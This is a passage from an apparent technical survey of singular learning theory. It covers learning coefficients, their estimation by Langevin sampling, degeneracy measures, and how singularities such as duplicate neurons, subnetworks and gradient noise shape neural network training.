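Cullen and colleagues apply this to networks with one layer of squaring neurons. With n neurons, d inputs and p outputs, they obtain λ = n(d + p − 1)/2 for generic weights, provided that the number of coefficients does not limit the dimension and the architecture has no defect. The defective network described earlier, with ten inputs, three neurons and one output, has a function set of dimension 27, so its λ is 27/2. The formula for networks without a defect would give 15.

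Where the rank drops, it no longer determines λ, but it does limit the possible values. For a network with N weights and Jacobian rank r at w,

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ (N + r)/4.

K rises quadratically in r directions, and each contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient. In the other N − r directions the function changes only at second order or higher, so K rises no faster than a fourth power, and each of these directions contributes at most 1/4.

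| Map and weights | Rank r | r/2 | Local λ | (N + r)/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uvᵀ, u ≠ 0 and v ≠ 0 | 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 7/4 |
| uvᵀ, u = 0 and v ≠ 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3/2 |
| uvᵀ, u = v = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ab, a = b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w³, w = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| two tanh neurons, outgoing weights 1 and 2, incoming weights 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/4 |

Kohn and colleagues point out that λ is half the rank whenever the quadratic approximation of K is exact, and they interpret this as a bias towards critical parameters. In the table, λ for uvᵀ falls from 3/2 to 1 when u becomes zero, but it stays at 1 when v becomes zero too, even though the rank falls from 2 to 0. For ab, the drop in rank at the origin leaves λ unchanged and only raises the multiplicity from 1 to 2. The rank therefore does not reliably indicate the size of the bias at the most degenerate weights.

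### Cusps lower λ, but exceptional nodes do not

Graziani (2026) proved in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* that λ need not fall at a singular point of the function set.

The theorem covers fully connected networks with monomial activations for which the function typically determines the weights up to rescaling and finitely many choices. It assumes that the data are the function's coefficients observed with Gaussian noise. The weights must lie in a bounded region defined by polynomial inequalities, with a smooth prior that is positive throughout, and some weight setting inside the region must give the true function. As with exceptional singularities, the true function must require the whole network and must not be a limit of functions that don't require it.

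Let d be the number of weights minus the number of independent rescalings, which is also the dimension of the function set. Under these conditions:

- If the Jacobian has rank d at every real weight setting in the region that gives the true function, then λ = d/2 and m = 1, as for a typical function.
- If the rank is r < d at such a weight setting inside the region, then λ ≤ (d + r)/4, which is less than d/2.

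In the previous section's terms, a cusp at real weights inside the region lowers λ, while a node has no effect unless it is also a cusp. The upper bound comes from the same argument as (N + r)/4, except that Graziani first removes the rescaling directions, along which K does not change.

This step is one reason every neuron must be in use. At the origin of uvᵀ, rescaling does not move the weights, so it gives no direction to remove. With d = 3 and r = 0, Graziani's bound would give 3/4, but λ is 1.

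The crossing curve (t² − 1, t³ − t) shows why a node does not change the learning coefficient λ. K rises quadratically around each of the two values of t that give the crossing point. Each value contributes a volume proportional to √ε, so the total volume is also proportional to √ε. The crossing changes the constant c, but λ is 1/2 there, as it is everywhere else on the curve. A node therefore affects only the bounded term of the free energy.

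The exceptional singularity (u², v²) from the previous section is an example of this kind. Here d = 8, and the Jacobian has rank 8 at every weight setting that gives the function, so λ = 4 and m = 1. The set crosses itself at this function, but Bayesian learning follows the same λ/n law there as at a nearby smooth point.

Conversely, λ can fall where the function set is smooth. In Graziani's example, a single neuron with one input computes b(ax)ʳ. Its function set is a line, but at the zero function K = b²a^(2r), so λ = 1/(2r), compared with 1/2 at every other function. The learning coefficient therefore depends on how the weights parametrise the function set as well as on the set's shape.

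If all activations have the same degree and that degree exceeds the bound of Kohn and colleagues, there are no cusps at functions that need the whole network. In these networks, λ can fall below d/2 only at functions that a smaller network or one with a lower-rank weight matrix can compute, or at limits of such functions.

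## Measuring degeneracy in trained networks

For a large network, we cannot resolve the singularities of K in practice. We also do not know K, because it is an average over a data distribution that we can only sample. *The Local Learning Coefficient* therefore estimates λ from how much the loss rises, on average, at random weights near the trained ones.

### From volume to average loss

Suppose we draw weights with a probability density proportional to e^(−tK(w)), where t is large. If the volume of weights with K < ε is proportional to ε^λ, the average of K over these draws is λ/t, so multiplying the average by t gives λ. For example, if K = w⁶, then λ = 1/6 and the average is 1/(6t).

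The estimator replaces K with the training loss L and keeps the draws close to the trained weights w*. It samples from a density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and computes

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

Here n is the number of training examples, and nβ replaces t. The γ term pulls the samples back towards w*, because otherwise they could drift to an unrelated minimum with a different λ.

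Setting β = 1/log n makes the average of nL(w) approximately equal to the free energy. The free energy exceeds n times the loss of the best weights by about λ log n, and the average exceeds the same quantity by about λ/β. Watanabe proved in 2013 that, with this β, the estimate of λ is unbiased in the limit of large n. Its random error is of order √(λ/(2 log n)), which is about 6 for λ = 1,000 and a million examples.

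To draw the samples, the method uses *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from w*, each step changes the weights by

(ε/2)·(γ(w* − w) − nβ∇L(w)) + noise of variance ε,

where ε now stands for the step size. A small batch of data supplies the gradient, so a step costs about as much as a training step.

| Setting | If too small | If too large |
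|---|---|---|
| pull γ | samples drift to other minima | the pull outweighs the loss |
| step size ε | samples spread too slowly, so λ̂ is too low | numerical errors make λ̂ too high or infinite |
| number of steps | λ̂ is too low | wasted computation |

A simple case shows how these settings interact. A direction in which the loss rises as ½hx² should contribute 1/2 to λ, but with the pull it contributes

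½ · nβh/(nβh + γ).

A direction counts almost fully toward the estimate if its curvature h is far above γ/(nβ), and hardly at all if h is far below that. The samples need roughly 1/(ε(nβh + γ)) steps to spread out in that direction.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* estimates λ to be about 1,000 for a network with 1,863,690 parameters trained on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits). At the paper's setting of γ = 100, a direction with curvature 0.018 adds only half of what it should to the estimate. The sampling chains also ran for only 400 steps of size 10⁻⁵, and a nearly flat direction needs about 1,000 steps. The true λ may therefore be much larger than the estimate.

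### Tests on networks with known λ

Deep linear networks allow a direct test of the estimates, because Aoyagi's formula gives their exact λ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* generated random networks with about a thousand to 100 million weights and reports 54 to 100 runs for each order of magnitude in size. Some runs failed because the sampler diverged. The remaining estimates followed the exact values closely at every size, including when the weights were found by gradient descent. The paper plots the errors but doesn't give their average.

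In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) ran a smaller test by training linear networks with 100 inputs, r hidden neurons and 100 outputs. For these networks, λ should be 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to his estimates has the terms 87.3r − 0.429r², so the coefficients are 13–14% too small.

The larger test was also flawed, because Aoyagi's formula gives the global λ, which is only a lower bound on the local value at a particular weight setting. For example, a 3-2-3 network with W₂ = 0 and W₁ of rank 2 computes the zero matrix. The loss rises quadratically in the six entries of W₂, so the local λ is 3, while the global value is 5/2. A perfect estimate of the local λ would therefore appear to be 20% too high.

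Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this flaw by computing the exact local λ, which in a deep linear network is half the smallest codimension among the pieces of the fibre that pass through the weights. They could compute it at arbitrary optimal weights for networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, and at the most degenerate weights for networks of up to 100 million.

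In a comparison of five samplers, plain Langevin sampling underestimated λ at the most degenerate weights but was accurate at more typical ones. Two variants that adapt the step size to each weight were less sensitive to the overall step size and better at ranking networks by λ, but they overestimated λ at typical weights.

No theorem guarantees that these samplers converge for such networks. Existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, but the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, whose gradient can grow faster than that. For the loss w⁴, a gradient step of size s takes w to w − 4sw³. If w² > 1/(2s), the step overshoots zero and lands farther from it than before, and the next step overshoots by even more. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem.

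For nonlinear networks, Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, could only compare two sampling methods, one using small batches and the other using full gradients. The two methods gave nearly identical estimates on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This shows that small batches do little harm on that network, but the two methods could share other errors. Furman and Lau accept that accuracy on nonlinear networks will remain unproven until someone derives exact values.

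Linear networks are also only mildly singular, so testing the estimator on them does not show how well it handles more severe singularities, such as the one in the earlier two-neuron tanh network.

### Comparison with Hessian and Fisher rank

The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a network that fits the truth exactly, with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the Hessian of K equals the Fisher matrix, so both have the same rank as the Jacobian. As we saw in the previous section, half of this rank equals λ only where the loss is locally a sum of squares.

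For K = a²b², λ is 1/2 at the origin, but half the rank is 0. Counting flat directions also gives 0, because K doesn't change when we move from the origin along either axis. That answer is too low because changing both weights at once makes K positive.

A numerical rank also depends on the cut-off below which eigenvalues are treated as zero. At the point (a, 0), the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 2a². When a = 0.001, the non-zero eigenvalue is only 2·10⁻⁶, so a program that ignores eigenvalues below 10⁻⁵ gives rank 0, though the exact rank is 1. The sampling estimate has a similar cut-off at γ/(nβ), but it can also detect increases in the loss that don't appear in the second derivatives.

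The Fisher matrix contains information beyond its rank. Shirodkar measures how quickly it shrinks as the weights approach a singularity. If K scales like t^(2k) at distance t from the singularity along some direction, the Fisher matrix's value in that direction scales like t^(2(k−1)). For the map w³, the Fisher matrix is 9w⁴, so 2(k − 1) = 4 and k = 3. This gives the correct λ = 1/(2k) = 1/6 without sampling.

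This rule works only where the fibre is smooth. For K = a²b², the fibre K = 0 consists of the two axes, which cross at the origin. Approaching the origin along the diagonal gives K = t⁴, so the rule would return 1/4 instead of 1/2. Shirodkar treats each branch of the fibre separately at such crossings, and notes that sampling still gives an overall estimate when the branches cannot be identified.

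Furman and Lau also tested whether the estimate changes when the weights are rescaled in a way that alters the Hessian's eigenvalues but not the function. In small ReLU networks, it stayed constant as they varied the scale over eight orders of magnitude. However, they set each weight's step size using the known scale, which is not available for an ordinary trained network.

### What distorts the estimate

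The formula assumes that w* is a minimum, but training often stops before reaching one. If the loss at w* is Δ higher than at a nearby minimum that the samples reach, the estimate is too low by nβΔ. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so with an excess loss of 0.01, a true λ of 1,000 would be estimated as about 280. A large enough excess makes the estimate negative. A rise in estimated λ during training may therefore partly reflect the weights moving closer to a minimum.

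*The Local Learning Coefficient* recommends smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull if estimates are negative, but warns that these changes can hide the local geometry. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proposes changing the loss instead. Its *behavioural loss* is the mean squared difference between the outputs at w and those at w*, so w* is always a minimum. This loss also distinguishes functions that make different errors but have the same average loss.

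Estimates of λ can also differ from the true value because the data are finite. For K = a²b² with a uniform prior on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, λ is 1/2 and we can calculate the average loss without sampling error. The resulting estimate is 0.39 for n = 10⁴, 0.42 for n = 10⁶ and still only 0.46 for n = 10¹². It converges slowly because of the logarithm in the volume law.

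Lakkapragada's experiments with polynomials show a stronger effect. A polynomial with d + 1 freely chosen coefficients is a regular model with λ = (d + 1)/2, but his estimates for degrees up to 1,000 were lower. He suggests that different polynomials can agree on the restricted range of inputs, but polynomials that agree on an interval must be identical.

A more likely explanation is that the data hardly constrain many of the coefficients. If the inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the average of (x¹⁰)² is about 5·10⁻⁸, so large changes to the coefficient of x¹⁰ barely affect the loss. He also used only 500 examples, which cannot determine more than 500 coefficients.

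Bushnaq and colleagues suggest building this dependence on scale into the learning coefficient by defining it at a chosen loss tolerance ε, as the slope of log V(ε) against log ε. For the earlier example K = w⁶ + 10⁻⁶w², the coefficient is about 1/6 for tolerances well above 10⁻⁹ and about 1/2 for tolerances far below it. They propose choosing a tolerance that suits the question, such as the variation between networks trained from different random starting weights.

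In practice, the settings already fix such a scale. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) uses the batch size as n. With a batch of 100, nβ is 22 instead of 72,000, so the samples cover a much wider range of losses.

Watanabe's theorem does not cover the pull towards w*, because the theorem applies to a bounded neighbourhood and the γ term only makes distant weights improbable. *The Local Learning Coefficient* conjectures that, for suitable γ, using this term gives the same λ as restricting the weights to the neighbourhood.

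*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises the "ad-hoc localizing term" and the long sampling runs. It instead uses a small number of samples to estimate the volume of weights near w* that give similar outputs. Volume at one tolerance is a different quantity from λ, which measures how the volume changes with the tolerance.

Developers of the method reply that most applications only need to compare similar networks or checkpoints. Constant errors then matter less, but the sampler can still distort a comparison. Hitchcock and Hoogland tracked λ for single attention heads in a four-layer transformer. One of the adaptive samplers gave consistent curves over training, but plain Langevin sampling did not. They warn that the plain sampler can return plausible but wrong values with no obvious sign of failure.

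### Changes during training

In deep linear networks, we can check what a change in λ means. Furman and Lau started gradient descent from very small weights, so the rank of the matrix the network learned increased in steps. Between these steps, the weights stayed near points where the loss was almost flat. Each drop in the loss came with a rise in estimated λ, as we would expect from a network that uses more independent directions.

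Researchers have looked for similar steps in transformers. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite several studies of language models with up to 100 million parameters in which changes in estimated λ coincided with changes in behaviour. In a study of small transformers by Hoogland and colleagues, estimated λ changed as in-context learning emerged, which is the ability to use information from earlier in the input to improve predictions. The timing supports a link between degeneracy and internal structure but does not show that one causes the other.

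*The Local Learning Coefficient* also reports experiments with different training settings for ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds per setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower estimated λ and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss near zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that this way of estimating λ can distinguish models with similar training losses.

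The training settings in the ResNet experiments could have affected λ and accuracy separately, so the results do not show that lower λ caused the better accuracy. The exact λ of these networks is unknown, so the estimates are useful only for comparison.

### Grokking

Some networks fit their training data early but learn to generalise only much later, a delay known as *grokking*. Cullen and colleagues studied it in networks with one layer of squaring neurons that learn addition modulo a prime. They argue that the generalising solution has a lower λ than the memorising one, so Bayesian learning favours it. In their experiments, estimated λ tracked the onset of generalisation.

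Cullen and colleagues' general formula shows how the number of neurons in use could affect λ. Each of the two input numbers is encoded as p inputs, one set to 1 and the rest to 0, so the network has 2p inputs. It also has p outputs. A generic active neuron then contributes (3p − 1)/2 to λ, or 79 for p = 53. If a solution needs fewer neurons than the network has, they suggest counting only the distinct active ones, provided the solution is locally smooth.

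That condition matters because an idle neuron can still add to λ. If its outgoing weights are zero but its incoming weights are not, changing any of the p outgoing weights usually changes the function to first order, so the neuron adds about p/2 to λ, or 26.5 for p = 53.

λ does not tell us when the transition will happen. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. He tested whether the logarithm of the waiting time depends linearly on the change in free energy. The slope had the predicted sign, but the fit was weak. In 60 small networks of another kind, the sign of the slope depended on how he detected the transitions, and he judged that experiment inconclusive.

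The solution that generalises does not always have the lower λ. In another of Lakkapragada's experiments, on sine waves, a wide ReLU network intended to memorise the data had a lower estimated λ than a linear model built from sine and cosine functions.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* addresses this issue in a reply to the critic Joar Skalse. It agrees that λ measures how complex a function is for one particular model, not how complex the function is in itself. Its example is a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1,

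w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The simple function f₁ has λ = 1/2, while the random table has λ = 1/16, so this model favours the table. The paper suggests that the weights of real networks act more like a program's source code than like such a tuning knob, and that λ may therefore depend less on the choice of model. This remains a conjecture.

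### Compression

The volume law connects λ to the number of bits needed to store a network. Specifying a region that occupies a fraction V of weight space takes log₂(1/V) bits. Halving a small loss tolerance divides the volume by about 2^λ, so specifying the smaller region takes about λ more bits. For the MNIST network, each halving would add about 1,000 bits if the estimate is right, compared with 930,000 for a regular model with as many weights.

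*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) tests this idea on the Pythia family of transformer language models. It compares estimated λ with how much compression the models tolerate, such as storing each weight with fewer bits. The two are closely correlated, in some cases linearly.

The theory does not guarantee this relationship for practical compression methods, because the count of λ bits assumes a code adapted to the shape of the low-loss region. Rounding every weight separately uses bits even on directions that do not affect the function, so it can need far more storage than this count implies.

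### Which inputs constrain the same directions

We cannot tell from a single number which parts of the data make a direction steep or flat. *The Loss Kernel* uses the same local samples but records the loss on each input separately. It then calculates the covariance between the losses on every pair of inputs. A large positive covariance means the same changes to the weights tend to harm both predictions.

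Suppose the loss is L₁(u) + L₂(v), where u and v are separate groups of weights. The sampling density is then a product of one factor for u and one for v, so the losses on the two tasks have zero covariance. The low-loss region also splits into independent parts, and their learning coefficients add.

*The Loss Kernel* tested this prediction on a two-layer transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. Among 10,000 inputs, covariances between the two tasks were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. This is consistent with separate mechanisms for the two tasks, but the paper had no independent account of how the network performs either one. When applied to an image classifier on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the same method placed dogs, birds and vehicles in separate groups, broadly matching ImageNet's label hierarchy.

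*Susceptibilities* measure how the region of good weights responds to a change in the data. If a number h controls the data distribution, the susceptibility of a quantity φ(w) is the rate at which its average over the local samples changes with h, divided by nβ. It is approximately

−Cov(φ(w), ∂L/∂h),

so we can estimate it without retraining the network.

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-million-parameter transformer on 16 × 16 grids. In every grid, a connected path of occupied cells ran from bottom to top, and a parameter h controlled how many cells were occupied. The susceptibility for cells essential to the path suggested that sparser grids make the rule easier to learn. When they retrained the model with more of the sparser grids, it learned to produce connected paths sooner.

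## How singularities affect training

Gradient descent changes a network's weights, but the loss depends on the weights only through the function they give. We can write the loss as L(w) = ℓ(f_w), where ℓ assigns an error to each function. Let g be the gradient of ℓ at f_w, the direction in function space in which the error rises fastest. The chain rule gives

∇L(w) = Jᵀg.

If Jh = 0 for some weight direction h, the gradient has no component along h, because ∇L·h = g·Jh = 0. The Jacobian also limits how the function can move. Under *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, the function has velocity

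−JJᵀg,

as Achour, Kohn and Rauhut (2026), in *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks*, write it. The part of g that is perpendicular to every velocity available at the current weights has no effect.

The map ab shows how training slows near a singularity. Suppose the target is 1 and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Gradient flow directly in function space would take the output from 0 to ½ in 0.69 units of time. Gradient flow in the weights multiplies the output's speed by a² + b², so reaching ½ takes 4.6 units from a = b = 0.01 and 6.9 from a = b = 0.001. If the weights start at a = b = 0, they never move.

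### Critical points that come from the map

A *critical point of the loss* is a weight setting where ∇L = 0. Whether a weight setting meets this condition depends on the data, whereas whether it is a critical parameter depends only on the rank of the Jacobian. Trager and colleagues call a critical point of the loss *pure* if its function is also a critical point of the error on the function set. Otherwise they call it *spurious*, meaning that some nearby functions reduce the error to first order, but no small change to the current weights moves the network's function towards them.

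Marchetti and colleagues give an example with a linear network of two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. The target is the identity matrix I, and the error is the sum of the squared differences between the matrix entries. Consider the weights

W₂ with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), W₁ with rows (½, ½) and (1, 1).

Every entry of the product is ½, so the error is 1. The function set contains all 2×2 matrices, so moving the product towards I would reduce the error. But the Jacobian has rank 3 here, and the direction missing from its image is the one towards I, so all eight partial derivatives of the loss are zero.

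This point is a saddle, so the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. If we change the rows of W₂ to (1 − 2ε, ε) and (1 + 2ε, −ε), and the second row of W₁ to (1 + ε, 1 − ε), the product W₂W₁ has ½ + ε² on the diagonal and ½ − ε² elsewhere. The error is then (1 − 2ε²)², which reaches zero at ε = 1/√2. A step of ε = 0.01 lowers it by only 0.0004.

If the function set fills an open region of the space around it and the error is convex, as the squared error is, then every critical point of the loss is either a global minimum or a critical parameter, where the Jacobian J of the map from parameters to functions lacks full rank. At a critical point of the loss, Jᵀg = 0, where g is the gradient of the error with respect to the function. If J has full rank, this implies g = 0, so the point is a global minimum.

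Marchetti and colleagues report that, in fully connected networks with monomial activations, spurious critical points have a positive probability of being local minima rather than saddles.

Some architectures avoid the problem. Achour and colleagues study linear convolutional networks on one-dimensional signals whose filters move by more than one position at a time. With enough generic data, every critical point of the squared error that does not give the zero function has full Jacobian rank and gives a smooth point of the function set. They prove that gradient flow from generic weights does not converge to the zero function.

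### How duplicate neurons cause plateaus

In a nonlinear network, a *plateau*, a long stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes, can begin when two neurons become duplicates. Suppose that aσ(b·x) is the best fit a single neuron can achieve, and consider the two-neuron network

a₁σ(b₁·x) + a₂σ(b₂·x).

Suppose a network with one hidden neuron, with input weights b and output weight a, is at a critical point of the loss. A network with two hidden neurons computes the same function if b₁ = b₂ = b, a₁ = λa and a₂ = (1 − λ)a, for any number λ. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that this entire line consists of critical points of the loss. To first order, changing any weight of either neuron moves the function in a direction that the single neuron's weights could already move it, and the loss is stationary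 in all those directions. In the same way, any critical point of a network with one hidden layer gives lines of critical points in a network with one more hidden neuron.

To see whether the loss can fall from such a line, we separate the neurons by setting

b₁ = b + (1 − λ)δ and b₂ = b − λδ.

The first-order changes cancel. The second-order terms change the loss by

½λ(1 − λ)·δᵀAδ,

where A is the sum of r·a·σ″(b·x)·xxᵀ over the training examples, and r is the derivative of each example's error with respect to the output.

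If A is positive definite, separating the neurons raises the loss for λ between 0 and 1 and lowers it for λ outside that range. Fukumizu and Amari proved that in this case, if the smaller network is at a strict minimum with a positive definite Hessian, the points between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest of the line consists of saddles. If A is negative definite, the saddles are between 0 and 1 and the local minima are outside. If A has both positive and negative eigenvalues, every point on the line is a saddle.

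The loss is constant along the line, so the gradient does not move the weights towards its end. Updates based on single examples move the weights randomly along the line until they reach a part where separating the neurons lowers the loss. Amari and colleagues point out that larger steps do not solve the problem, because weights that leave the line may return to it.

Fukumizu and Amari tested this with three tanh neurons, two inputs and 100 training examples. When training started near a local minimum of this kind, the error stayed almost flat for about 50,000 passes through the data and then suddenly dropped. They had to select the data and starting weights, because in many cases A had eigenvalues of both signs. The theorem on local minima is also limited to networks with one output. With several outputs, every point on the line is a saddle.

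### Slow directions and the natural gradient

Learning can also stall near a singularity that has no local minima. Amari and colleagues illustrate this with a cone whose points are

ξ·(1, cos θ, sin θ).

The two parameters are ξ and θ, and at ξ = 0 every θ gives the tip. For the target (1, 1, 0), which lies on the cone at ξ = 1 and θ = 0, gradient flow on half the squared distance is

dξ/dt = 1 + cos θ − 2ξ, dθ/dt = −ξ sin θ.

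The first equation quickly brings ξ close to (1 + cos θ)/2. If θ is far from 0, this value is small, so θ changes slowly, which produces the plateau. At θ = 5π/6, for example, ξ settles near 0.067 and θ changes at a rate of only 0.034.

The *natural gradient* multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. On the cone, it leaves the preferred value of ξ unchanged but changes the second equation to dθ/dt = −sin θ/ξ. At the same point, θ turns at a rate of 7.5, more than 200 times as fast as under ordinary gradient descent. Amari and colleagues ran both methods on the cone, a simple neural network and a mixture of two Gaussians. Ordinary gradient descent slowed down near the singularity in all three, while the natural gradient did not.

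In function space, the natural gradient replaces JJᵀ with a projection onto the available velocities. This corrects for a direction in which the function responds weakly, but it cannot add a missing one. Exactly at the spurious critical point of the 2×2 network, the projection of g is zero, so natural gradient descent stays there, as ordinary gradient descent does.

The method also requires a lot of computation. The Fisher matrix of the 89,610-weight digit network from an earlier section has about eight billion entries. Amari and colleagues describe a variant that requires less computation by updating an estimate of the matrix's inverse from each new example.

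### When a singular function is the best fit

A singular function can also attract training by being the closest function to many different targets. The cusp y² = x³, whose points are (t², t³), is a simple example. For a target (a, b), the squared distance to a point on the curve minus the squared distance to the cusp is

t²(t⁴ + t² − 2bt − 2a).

The part t² − 2bt − 2a is never negative if a ≤ −b²/2, so the cusp is the nearest point to every such target. These targets make up about 40% of the disc of radius 1 around the cusp. By contrast, a smooth point of a plane curve can be nearest only to targets on the line perpendicular to the curve there, which has no area.

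Gradient descent on t can end at the cusp of the curve (t², t³) even when other points on the curve are closer to the target (a, b). The derivative of (t², t³) is zero at t = 0, so t = 0 is a critical point of the loss for every target, and it is a local minimum whenever a is negative. For the target (−0.1, 1), for example, training from a small enough t ends at the cusp, although other points on the curve are closer.

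Marchetti and colleagues suggest that singularities of this kind favour smaller networks, because singular functions often come from subnetworks. But not every singular point is the best fit for a large region of targets. For example, the zero matrix is the singular point at the tip of the cone of matrices uvᵀ, but it is never the closest matrix in the cone to a non-zero target, because the best approximation of rank at most one keeps the target's largest singular value, which is non-zero.

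Subnetworks of a tanh network with one hidden layer and biases are not such points either. If a subnetwork gives the best fit, the remaining error must be perpendicular to σ(b·x + c) for every b and c, because the idle neuron could add any multiple of these functions. Sums of tanh neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so the remaining error must be zero. If training such a network stops at a subnetwork that does not fit the target, the reason must therefore lie in the weights.

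### Subnetworks as critical points

A *strict subnetwork* has at least one neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. If σ(0) = 0, the loss has zero derivative with respect to all these weights, because changing any one of them alone leaves the network's output unchanged. Any critical point of the smaller network is therefore also a critical point of the larger one.

Shahverdi and colleagues study training with the squared error when there is enough data to reduce it to finding the function nearest to a target. They call a set of weights *critically exposed* if the targets for which it contains a critical point include an open region. A randomly chosen target then has a positive probability of producing a critical point in the set. In 2025 they proved that strict subnetworks of fully connected polynomial networks are critically exposed if the activation function σ satisfies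 σ(0) = 0 and every hidden layer keeps at least one neuron.

Counting dimensions shows why. In the earlier example with σ(z) = z³ + z² and two inputs, the functions have seven coefficients, and those given by one neuron form a three-dimensional family. Each function in this family is a critical point for every target that differs from it by a vector perpendicular to the family's three tangent directions. For each function, these targets form a four-dimensional space. As the function varies over the three-dimensional family, these spaces fill an open region of the seven-dimensional space.

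For the convolutional networks in the same paper, the targets for which some nonzero subnetwork is a critical point do not fill a full-dimensional region. The Jacobian has full rank N wherever the network's function is nonzero, so each such weight setting is a critical point only for targets in a space of dimension D − N, where D is the number of coefficients. If the subnetworks form a set of dimension k, these targets together have dimension at most k + D − N, which is less than D because k is less than N. In the earlier convolutional example with five weights, setting three of them to zero gives k = 2, so the targets have dimension at most D − 3.

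Shahverdi and colleagues mention an experiment by Blumenfeld and colleagues in which convolutional networks learned well even though almost all their initial weights were zero. But the theorem covers only networks with one filter per layer. In a network with many channels, a channel whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero gets no gradient.

The theorem does not determine whether the critical points are local minima or saddles. For tanh networks with one hidden layer and one output, Fukumizu and Amari had already proved that a neuron with zero incoming and outgoing weights gives a saddle whatever its bias. Training with exact gradients would therefore usually move the weights away from such a point, although slowly.

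### Gradient noise pulls weights towards subnetworks

In practice, each training step computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, which makes the gradient noisy. At a strict subnetwork, the gradient for the removed neuron's weights is zero on every example, so it has no noise. Near the subnetwork, the noise in that gradient is roughly proportional to the size of those weights.

Noise of this kind can make weights shrink even when their expected value grows. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the expected weight grows about 130-fold in 100 steps. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.9 in total, so after 50 of each it is about 0.005 times its original size.

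Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, turn this into a condition on the loss. Let θ be the distance from such a setting along one direction, κ the curvature of the loss there and ζθ the size of the noise. They model training as a continuous random process, in which log θ drifts at the rate −(κ + ζ²/2). The setting attracts training if

κ + ζ²/2 > 0,

which is possible even if κ is negative and the loss has a maximum there. For the loss ¼(θ² − 1)², the minima are at θ = ±1 and κ = −1 at θ = 0. If ζ exceeds √2, training ends at the maximum instead of a minimum. In several dimensions, Chen and colleagues prove only a sufficient condition for attraction.

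Their theory also covers pairs of neurons that have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. Both neurons get the same gradient on every batch, so they stay identical.

The experiments used two image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. After training, many layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons, as the theory predicts. Smaller batches also increase the noise, so they should have the same effect, but changing the batch size produced a more complicated pattern. Both classifiers are convolutional networks with many channels, so the result for networks with one filter per layer does not apply to them.

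Chen and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why a long initial phase with a high learning rate can help a network generalise. In a linear model, they show that noise prevents the network from learning any component of the data whose signal is below a threshold proportional to the learning rate. Lowering the rate later allows weaker components to grow, but a longer initial phase leaves them closer to zero, so they take longer to emerge. In the image classifiers, extending the initial phase after the training loss and test accuracy had levelled off still led to fewer distinct neurons and higher final test accuracy. The experiment does not show that fewer distinct neurons caused the improvement.

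### Why gradient flow does not reach some subnetworks

Without noise, a ReLU network has a barrier against losing neurons in this way. Let p be the vector of a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias, and q the vector of its outgoing weights. The rescaling symmetry implies

p·∇_pL = q·∇_qL.

Under gradient flow, the quantity

c = ‖p‖² − ‖q‖²

therefore stays constant.

A neuron whose weights are all zero has c = 0. If p = (0.3, 0.4) and q = 0.2 at the start, then c = 0.21, so the length of p can never fall below √0.21 ≈ 0.46. Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to groups of neurons that lose all their connections to the rest of the network, in *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*. For a group to become disconnected, its neurons' values of c must add up to zero, which has probability zero if the initial weights are independent draws from a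 continuous distribution. Even if the sum is zero, gradient flow cannot disconnect the group in finite time.

The result does not rule out every subnetwork. In the example, q can reach zero while the length of p stays at or above 0.46. The neuron is then inactive and the network computes a smaller network's function, but the weights are not singular in the sense used by Nurisso and colleagues, who study singular points of the set of weights with given values of c, not of the function set.

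Conservation of c can also prevent a network from learning certain functions. If a neuron has a single outgoing weight and c is negative, that weight can never reach zero, so it cannot change sign. Nurisso and colleagues trained a small network to output −(x₁ + x₂) for positive inputs and found that it could learn this function from an initial weight of √3 but not from an initial weight of 1.

Ordinary training departs from gradient flow in ways that remove this protection:

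| Departure from gradient flow | Effect on c |
|---|---|
| finite steps of size η | each step adds η²(‖∇_pL‖² − ‖∇_qL‖²) |
| random batches | these changes continue even where the average gradient is zero |
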